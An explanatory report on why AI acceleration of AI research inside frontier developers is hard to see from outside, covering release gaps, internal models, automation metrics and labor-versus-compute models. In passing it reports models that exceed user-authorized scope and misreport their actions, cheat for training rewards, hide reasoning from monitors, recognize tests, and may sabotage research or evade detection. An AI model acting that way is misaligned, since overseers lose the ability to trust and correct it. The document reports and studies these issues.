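# Why AI-driven research acceleration inside AI developers is hard to see from outside

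## What research acceleration is and who is trying to see it

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the best capability of the day) use their own AI systems to do part of the research that produces the next systems. When this makes the research faster, AI progress speeds up too. The companies' own staff are the first to know, while people elsewhere find out late or have to guess, because the work is private and the companies publish little about how they do it.

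A researcher at an AI developer might be writing code with an internal model that finished training a few weeks ago and that only staff can use. Meanwhile, an outside analyst tracks AI progress on a chart of models that ends with the latest public release. The chart shows neither the internal model nor any effect it has on the speed of research.

A real case of this occurred with Anthropic's models in the autumn of 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) granted that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at the model Claude Mythos. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems improving AI systems.) That argument failed once the scores of unreleased models were plotted alongside those of the public ones.

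### How a developer makes a model

A frontier model starts with researchers' ideas about what might make it better than the last one, such as a different mix of training text, a change to the network's design or a new kind of practice problem. Researchers try these ideas in small experiments first, because testing every one at full size would take far too much computing power, or compute. The ideas that work go into pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, usually over weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of behavior more likely. Staff then test how capable and how dangerous the model is. Finally, the company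 releases the model, or holds it back for a while and keeps using it internally.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of where AI enters this process. It reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. The report divides the work between two jobs. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code, watch runs for crashes, find bugs, and build datasets and simulated environments.

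In mid-2025, AI was helping mostly with engineering. One machine learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. An employee of a frontier developer was using internal tools to generate around a thousand environments for reinforcement learning, far more than one person could have built. Models also judged other models' output on a massive scale, filtering training data and grading solutions. These are anecdotes, and people at a workshop on automation may well be keener users than their colleagues. But later figures also suggest that AI is helping with engineering. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, according to a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (Kwa, 2026).

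There is less evidence on the scientists' side. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases did better than human experts. It also says there is little data on how useful AI is for monitoring large training runs, a job that still involved a good deal of human improvisation.

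### Capability, automation and pace

People often conflate three quantities. The first is the capability of the developer's best internal model. The second is the extent of AI research automation, which is the use of AI to do work that researchers and engineers would otherwise do. This extent is roughly the share of that work AI does. The third is the progress speedup, which is how many times faster a developer's models improve than they did in some earlier reference period.

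A hypothetical developer illustrates how capability, the pace of progress and AI's share of research can vary separately. Its best model scores 150 on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its models gain 10 points a year, and AI does a fifth of its research.

- A year goes by as usual. The best model now scores 160, so capability has risen, while AI still does a fifth of the work and the pace is still 10 points a year.
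- Staff hand most of their coding to the model, and AI's share of the work climbs to three-fifths. The model is no more capable on the day after the handover than on the day before. Experiments still queue for the same chips, so the following year brings another 10 points.
- A new data center opens and many more experiments run at once. The pace rises to 15 points a year, a progress speedup of 1.5, and AI's share of the work has not moved.

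An outsider who saw only the 15 points might easily credit AI with the whole gain. Real cases are less clear. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025.

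Much of the public argument is about another number, the labor speedup, which is how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that at a speedup of 4, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and losing them but having its technical staff each do four hours of work in every hour. That work includes meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that speedup.

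The eightfold rise in merged code doesn't imply an eightfold labor speedup, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa used standard economic models to estimate the labor speedup from the rise in code. Assuming the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every model put the speedup from coding agents alone above 2, but others at METR dispute this conclusion. Even if labor speeds up by a factor of 2, research progress may not, because it also depends on compute, which faster work by staff doesn't increase.

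Developers can also confuse these quantities. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. Chan and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which AI does nearly all of the research but one human task, such as setting the overall direction, limits progress. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measured share of automated work.

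### Who is looking, and for what

The public mostly needs to know how much time it has to notice new capabilities and respond to them. Toner and colleagues point out that faster progress shortens that time. Investors want to know which developer is ahead and whether the lead will last, and for some years their interest helped everyone by encouraging companies to show their progress. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, reported that researchers doubted companies were hiding much, since a company's valuation depended on investors believing in its technical edge. The article also reported a worry that this could change once internal systems drive most of the research and secrecy becomes more valuable than public recognition.

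Rival firms want to know how far behind they are and which methods would close the gap. Developers' efforts to keep this information from rivals are a large part of why everyone else sees so little. Chan and colleagues rate a breakdown of a developer's compute use as highly sensitive because it would show competitors what resources the developer has and how productively it uses them.

Governments need warning early enough to act on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, describes AI's acceleration of AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments agree in advance on events that would force a rethink, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. A government would then have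 to know when the automated share passed one half. Sarma and colleagues think AI developers are best placed to track this, and that what outsiders infer from indirect signals "would be far less reliable".

Independent evaluators need enough access to check what a developer says about itself, and some get it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive non-public data, but kept the right to redact what METR published.

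### Why the evidence is patchy

Access of that kind is rare. Toner and colleagues describe information on research automation as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, which they attribute to the companies' incentives. Developers have little reason to put in the effort of collecting good data. Any data they do collect may be commercially sensitive, since the way a company uses its models in research could be part of its competitive advantage. A company that is raising money also has a motive to publish the figures that support its story. When the report came out in January 2026, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, did little to make indicators of research automation public.

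The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely extreme acceleration is, but broadly agreed that it is possible. The report therefore calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". In its scenario, AI takes over more and more of the research inside a company, and each model speeds up work on the next. Outsiders notice few effects until the resulting systems start operating in the wider world, when their impact is suddenly very large. A government that had planned around public models would get its warning only then.

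More openness might not settle the matter. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect an explosion of progress and people who expect a plateau can each fit the same facts to their view. At the time, models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Those expecting a plateau saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those expecting an explosion blamed the software around the model and expected a quick fix. Their report also arranges research work as a ladder, from engineering through running experiments and coming up with ideas to strategy and leadership. Full automation requires AI to do the work on the top rungs, and data on those may stay scarce until shortly before full automation arrives. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for either of the top two rungs.

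### What outsiders could measure

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research group GovAI, proposed 14 metrics in a March 2026 paper. Some track how far automation has gone or how fast AI is progressing. Others track oversight, meaning whether people still understand and control the research. The paper also discusses what could make each metric misleading.

| Metric | What it records | What can mislead |
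|---|---|---|
| 1. AI research evaluations | Model scores on tasks such as replicating a paper | Test material leaks into training data |
| 2. Human–AI comparison trials | Results of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | Results depend on the people's skill |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | How often monitoring catches a model under orders to sabotage research | Says nothing about unprompted sabotage |
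| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendencies such as deception or cheating on tasks | Models recognize tests |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Larger training runs can cause the gain |
| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of AI's help | Self-reports may not match output |
| 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Staff may understate it |
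| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity | Company priorities shift |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-made research outputs with defects | Reviews miss some defects |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Models may evade detection |
| 11. Researcher headcount and performance | Number and seniority of researchers, and the spread in their performance | Funding cycles, labor market, strategy |
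| 12. Compute distribution | Split of compute among training, experiments, internal use and customers | Market demand, efficiency breakthroughs |
| 13. Capital share | Compute's share of research spending | Chip prices, bigger training runs |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions that AI systems may take, and the human approval each needs | Practice departs from the written rules |

Most of these depend on records that only the developer holds, though outside groups can run the benchmark and misalignment tests on models they have access to. For estimates from public sources, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with compute distribution and headcount, but neither is strong evidence. A shift of compute from serving customers to internal use would suggest more automation, but public estimates are based on spending and cannot show in detail how the chips were used. Headcount is partly visible on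 sites such as LinkedIn, and a fall might mean that AI is replacing researchers. But people can become more valuable just before full automation, when they do the only work that AI still can't, so a developer deep into automation might keep hiring.

### Judging a signal

To interpret an outside sign of acceleration, it helps to ask what is happening inside the developer, what evidence of it outsiders can see, how long after the event that evidence appears, and what else could have produced it. Evidence that appears only some time after the change it reflects is a lagging signal, and Chan and colleagues concede that many of their own metrics are lagging.

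Revenue is a good first test because if AI help produces better models sooner, customers should pay more for them and sales should grow faster. The effect comes late, after training, testing, release and customers' decisions to buy. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, and found that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Todd also notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and that Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. That shift alone can make combined revenue grow faster each year, even if neither company's growth rate rises. For example, if one company earns 10 units and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns 1 unit and grows tenfold, their combined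 revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

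## Models that developers use before releasing them

Revenue is slow to reflect faster research partly because a developer's staff usually work with a model for weeks or months before customers can buy it. The release gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best public model. Analysts express it in months or in points on a capability index. The newest models are likely to help research most, but outsiders cannot yet try them.

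OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the release. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, using a version of the older GPT-3.5, it had already had GPT-4 for about three months.

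### From first staff use to general release

Developers give their own staff access to a model before releasing it. This takes little more than a working model and enough chips to run it, and researchers can start using the model for code and experiments the same day. Outsiders normally see nothing and learn the date later, if at all. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) takes the date for Claude Mythos Preview from its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. Anthropic's staff had an early version from February 24, 2026, and Anthropic first told the public about the model six weeks later, on April 7.

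Safety testing overlaps with this internal use. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, and a few outside evaluators may get access under an agreement with the company. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic had a chance to edit METR's summary before it appeared in the system card. An evaluator may therefore know about a model before the public does, but may not know when staff began using it or how they have used it since.

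The length of outside testing is a poor guide to the length of internal use. METR had GPT-5 for three weeks before release, and Delaney and colleagues present this as a sign that the internal period has shortened since GPT-4. But they add in a footnote that OpenAI's own testing may have begun earlier, so three weeks is only a minimum for the internal period.

The developer then adds safeguards, such as classifiers that detect and block requests for help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack. A company may delay a release until these work while its staff keep using the model without them. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Some staff also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. Outsiders can test the public safeguards after release but have no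 comparable way to check the internal ones.

Product work is mostly invisible too. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) says it involves interfaces, secure deployment with cloud partners, and extra training for skills that customers want. For example, customers may need Claude to be good at designing PowerPoint slides, which Anthropic's research doesn't require.

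Communications and legal staff also have to prepare the launch. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model. For internal use, the law requires developers to describe their plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report on the risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but it sets no minimum standard for the plan. Governments can also delay particular releases. The essay's examples are US export controls on Claude Fable and restrictions on GPT-5.6. Outsiders at least learn from such interventions that a model exists.

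In a restricted release, a developer gives a model only to selected customers. In April Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Other people could read the announcement and the system card but could not run their own tests. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available in June, between three and four months after its staff first used Mythos Preview.

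Even after a model's general release, outsiders may not see everything it can do for its developer. Delaney and colleagues define internal use to include any in-house version of a public model with enhanced capabilities, wider access or fewer filters. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research. If the block works, an outsider who tests the public version will underestimate how much the same model can help Anthropic's own researchers.

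### Models that outsiders know only from traces

Developers decide not to release some models. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex the following month. According to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), it did worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope that users had authorized and at reporting what it had done.

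A shelved model can still help with research. In a short note on the Wall Street Journal's report, Davis (2026) wrote that OpenAI would use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further research. The claim is second-hand, but one would expect it of a company that has already paid for the training. A chart of only released models would omit GPT-6.1 Astra, even if work on it improved later models.

Other internal models became known through their results. In the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) says an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis presented in November 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, some of which the company had published in October. Mills also attributes serious security incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face,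 a site that hosts AI models.

A proof shows that a model with a certain mathematical ability existed by a certain date. It gives little evidence of when staff first had the model or how good it is at other work. A model could be excellent at mathematics and still contribute little to AI research, where testing an idea often requires slow, expensive experiments.

### The gap at Anthropic in 2026

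Outsiders have better figures for Anthropic than for any other developer. In November 2026, METR published a chart of Anthropic models' scores on the AECI, the company's own version of a capability index called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The chart included several internal snapshots (versions of a model saved at different points in its development) and placed each at the date when most employees could use it.

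In *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post of November 24, Brinton used the chart to calculate the gap for each day from late February, when the early version of Mythos Preview appears, to late September, when a snapshot labeled Model 4 appears. The gap averaged about 5 AECI points. Allowing for the period when Anthropic's Fable model was rolled back raises the average to 5.4, and another variant of the calculation lowers it to 4.5.

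Averaging over days makes sense because a single day's comparison depends heavily on release timing. The gap jumps when staff get a better model and drops when the public gets one. But the average is accurate only if the chart is complete. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and if staff had a stronger snapshot that the chart leaves out, the true gap was larger.

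In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) finds a smaller gap in the same chart. Two of the internal snapshots share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At a trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress, while Brinton's 5 points would be about two months. The two results are compatible because dprkay's pairs, which may be versions of the same underlying model, leave out periods when staff had a new model and the public had nothing like it. Dprkay also warns that the error bars are very big, so a difference of less than 2 points may be noise.

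Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives newer figures. Its charts include three internal models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. The table gives the values reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on the charts. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better.

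| Model | Available to | AECI | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | Public | 169.9 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 (August) | Public | 174.6 | 0.248 |
| Internal model (August) | Staff | 175.8 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | Public | 177.4 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Public | 179.4 | 0.237 |
| Internal model (September) | Staff | 181.8 | 0.231 |
| Internal model (November) | Staff | 186.3 | 0.225 |

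The November model, the strongest that Anthropic was using internally, scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. That is a bigger gain than Fable 5.1 made over Fable 5. The September model also beat Fable 5.2, so in early December the public was at least two months behind Anthropic's staff. The 6.9-point gap was measured at a single moment in the release cycle, so it doesn't show that the gap had grown since Brinton's period.

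OpenAI also has an unreleased model, from November, which appears on a chart of pretraining loss that the company published that month. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the model as a hollow square and leaves it out of the trend line. Its loss was 0.732, compared with 0.761 for the public GPT-6.2 Astra. These losses cannot be compared with Anthropic's because OpenAI measured them on text from its own codebase. Nobody has published an index score for the model, so the size of OpenAI's gap in capability points is unknown.

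### Pressures that widen and narrow the gap

A fixed delay between internal use and public release hides more progress when progress speeds up. Suppose a developer's models gain 15 points a year and the public gets each one four months after staff do. The public's models are then 5 points behind the staff's. If the pace doubles to 30 points a year, the same delay leaves them 10 points behind.

When the gap between internal and public models changes, outsiders also misjudge the pace of research. If internal models gain 30 points a year while the gap grows from four months to six, public models gain only 25 points that year, equal to ten months of internal progress, and research looks slower than it is. If the gap instead shrank from six months to four, public models would gain 35 points and research would look faster than it is.

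Patel expects the gap to grow in months as well as in points. Preparing a release takes effort away from research, and that loss grows as the research becomes more valuable. Releases may also become unpopular once each new model threatens another group of workers, and companies may fear that governments will react. The benefit of releasing also falls, because a company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models a little sooner.

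The cases so far don't show the gap between internal and public models growing when measured in months. GPT-4 took seven months to reach the public, while a Mythos-class model took three to four. Anthropic then released several more public models within months of Fable 5. The preparation that Patel describes may also get cheaper, since AI systems can build interfaces and training environments too. But Patel's prediction is mostly about a later stage, when AI does much more of the research, and a few cases from 2022 to 2026 can't settle whether it is correct.

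Revenue and competition are the main reasons to release a model. Developers need money for chips, and a company that holds back its best model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Release also brings in large numbers of users, who discover abilities and failures that the company's own tests miss. The competitive pressure on the leading developer depends on the size of its lead. On Anthropic's December chart, Fable 5.2 scored 3 points above GPT-6.2 Astra, although Anthropic had tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. If that lead is real, Anthropic could keep its November model to itself and still sell a better model than OpenAI's best public one. If a rival were close, holding back the November model would cost Anthropic much more revenue.

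In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier companies. Of the 20 who clearly said what would happen to models able to speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. In a separate count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. "Internal" generally meant withheld from the public, but not necessarily from governments.

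These shares are rough. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of their participants through personal contacts and referrals, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The participants' reasons are more useful. Twelve mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors as a reason to hold models back, and ten mentioned limited compute, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments. One thought that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. But ten mentioned financial pressure to release models, including a startup founder who thought people overrated the chances of secrecy because AI companies have to raise billions every year and show growing revenue.

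One participant said a company could satisfy both pressures by training a large model, keeping it in-house, and using it to teach smaller, cheaper models that it then sells. New products would still arrive on schedule, so outsiders could not tell from the release dates that the gap was widening.

Safety policies can also widen the gap between internal use and public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying release unless internal use and development slow down as well, because a model's most consequential use may be in building its successor. The essay concedes that earlier release could help people misuse models and rival developers catch up. Patel proposes that developers wait until a model has been public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor.

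Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many staff no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest internal models. Staff worries included models that cheat to earn rewards in training and models that hide their reasoning from human monitors. Some staff wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

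The sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't say what share of staff agree with them. Its claim that both companies had much stronger unreleased models fits the chart Anthropic published ten days later, though whether 6.9 points counts as "far more powerful" is debatable. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models internal and give outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders would then see more of the models' output but still could not test the models themselves.

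## Why faster researchers do not mean equally faster AI progress

A new internal model may let a developer's staff get far more done, but the models they build won't improve faster by the same factor. Research also depends on compute, and some of each model's improvement comes from a larger training run that the company had planned anyway. To estimate the pace of AI progress from a report that engineers are more productive, an outsider needs numbers that developers don't publish.

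### From labor speedup to overall progress

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a rough formula for the conversion, in response to a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. The formula has two inputs. One is the labor speedup, and the other is experiment compute, the computing power available for testing research ideas. If both rose by the same factor, research would speed up by that factor. If only one rises, the gain is smaller:

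research progress = labor speedup^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of its level without AI help, so unchanged compute counts as 1. If compute stays at 1, each doubling of the labor speedup multiplies research progress by about 1.46. Economists call this kind of formula a Cobb-Douglas production function. More of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other, but each further reduction of the same size requires a larger increase to offset it.

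Research progress here means algorithmic progress, to which Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from giving training runs more compute. Faster staff don't supply that compute, so this third continues at its old pace:

overall progress = 2/3 × research progress + 1/3

With a labor speedup of 4, research goes about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the labor speedup was 1.55, which makes research about 1.27 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Todd also estimates 1.2 for overall progress, but starts from Greenblatt's view of the labor speedup, so the agreement adds little evidence.

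The formula gives the pace at one moment and leaves out diminishing returns. Once researchers have used up the easier ideas, the same effort produces less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Part of any speedup in research may therefore be needed just to maintain the previous pace of progress.

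### How much depends on the exponents

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and thinks a labor exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 is somewhat plausible, with the remainder going to compute. The table applies the formula to all three values, with experiment compute unchanged. The multiples of progress are rounded to the nearest 0.05.

| Exponent on labor | Research progress at a labor speedup of 4 | Overall progress at a labor speedup of 4 | Overall progress at a labor speedup of 1.55 | Labor speedup needed to double overall progress |
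|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.65 | 2.10 | 1.25 | 3.7 |

At a labor speedup of 1.55, the choice hardly matters because every row gives a modest gain. At 4, progress could rise by a third or double, depending on the choice. The uncertainty is greatest when inferring the labor speedup from the overall pace of progress. Even an outsider who learned that AI help had doubled a developer's pace could only place the labor speedup between 3.7 and 21.

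Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40x, roughly ten times what it had observed. In Greenblatt's formula, that implies an exponent on labor of about 0.25, below even the low case. Greenblatt was very skeptical of the estimate, and noted that a labor speedup of only about 8x would be enough in the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's staff may have had something other than labor speedup in mind when they answered questions about productivity. An employee might need four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI, but have chosen many of those tasks only because AI made them quick to do.

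According to Todd, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's capability index. If AI help alone had tripled the pace, the middle exponent implies that it made labor about 12 times faster. But the median researcher at Anthropic credited the preceding model, Opus 4.6, with only a doubling. Todd therefore thought an unusually large training run or a fluke was a more likely explanation than a research speedup.

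Research budgets could be used to estimate the exponents. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys the cheapest mix of labor and compute for its purpose, each input's exponent equals its share of research spending. No developer publishes that split. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, which points toward the low exponent, but that cost is not the same as a research budget. Another estimate is that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, but this doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on compute relative to salaries.

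Economists have also tried to use changes in relative prices to estimate how readily labor can replace experiment compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. A developer could learn more by giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress, but that would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

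Access to internal records may not be enough either. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about it.

### Waiting for chips, training runs and reviewers

Suppose testing an idea takes four days of staff work and six days of computing. If staff become four times as fast, the test takes seven days instead of ten, so the team gets through ideas about 1.4 times as fast. Even if the staff work took no time, the test would still take six days. The team could test several ideas at once if chips were free, but on a full cluster the extra experiments would have to wait.

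Staff with more time can get more out of the same chips. They can catch bugs before a run starts, stop a failing run early, try an idea at a smaller scale first, or choose more carefully which experiment to run next. The better these substitutes for compute work, the higher the exponent on labor. They have limits, because some methods that work in a small model fail in a large one, and only a large experiment will reveal the failure.

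The AI assistants also use research compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on the size of that share. The growth displaced few experiments if the share was tiny at the start, but if it is now substantial, the assistants speed up researchers' labor while leaving less compute for the experiments that labor is meant to produce.

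Full pretraining runs also cause delays, because faster engineers can't shorten a run much once it has begun. A better network design discovered in the second week of the run will usually have to wait for the next model. Staff can prepare that next run sooner, but it needs a large block of chips, which may still be in use.

Review is slow because a person has to understand a change before approving it, and reading unfamiliar code can take as long as writing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on automation inside the company, warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude produces it. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, leaving people to find the rest.

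### If the slowest step sets the pace

Greenblatt's formula gives a fairly optimistic estimate of the benefit of faster staff, because any increase in their speed helps at least a little. In a strict bottleneck model, by contrast, two inputs are needed in fixed proportions and the scarcer one determines output, so speeding up the other has no effect.

Kwa tested the strict model on one part of the chain, how researchers divide their time between coding and other work. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI. If coding became instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects. Because the model assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code, code output could at most double. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise, so the strict model fails, provided that the new code is comparable to the old and researchers use their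 time sensibly.

Kwa then tried milder versions. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and is 0 for a strict bottleneck and 1 for Cobb-Douglas. Each row below shows what an eightfold rise in code would imply.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in code written per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labor speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
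| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

The labor speedup barely changes with the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. When code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so only an enormous gain per hour could produce eight times the code, and that gain frees time for their other work. When code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding and a smaller gain per hour is enough. Kwa finds the first row implausible because it would mean that Anthropic's researchers hardly code anymore, and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

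Combined with Greenblatt's formula, this implies that producing eight times as much code speeds up labor by a factor of 2.83. Research then becomes about 1.77 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

The starting figure may be inflated. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per task. If Anthropic now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the middle of that range, its real output rose about 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate of the labor speedup then falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

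Some of the extra code also has little value. Kwa's examples from METR, which nobody would have written by hand, include a tool for drawing the dependencies among a project's tasks and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for one check. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush objected that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, real output rose only about 2.5-fold. Kwa's simplest formula, which takes the square root, would then give a labor speedup of about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess.

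Kwa's test covers only the division between code and a researcher's other work, so compute could still be a strict bottleneck for the research as a whole. Two members of Cunningham's team at METR (2026) wrote in a July note on their paper that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Lorica reports that METR later assessed Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

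Bottlenecks can also appear within the technology. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But experts have already worked for years on a developer's real training code. Cunningham and colleagues note that if such code runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum efficiency, further work can at most double its speed. And if two necessary processes each use half of the compute, a 52-fold reduction in one cuts the total by only 49%. Progress may then speed up for a while and slow again until AI also helps with the other process.

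### Evidence from ordinary software

Nobody outside a frontier AI developer can trace a gain in coding through to a finished model, but in ordinary software much of the process from writing code to releasing it is public. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared the two over the following months.

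For developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together, commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. The gap was wider for interactive agents alone, with lines of code rising by 741%, pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) by 65%, and releases by 20%.

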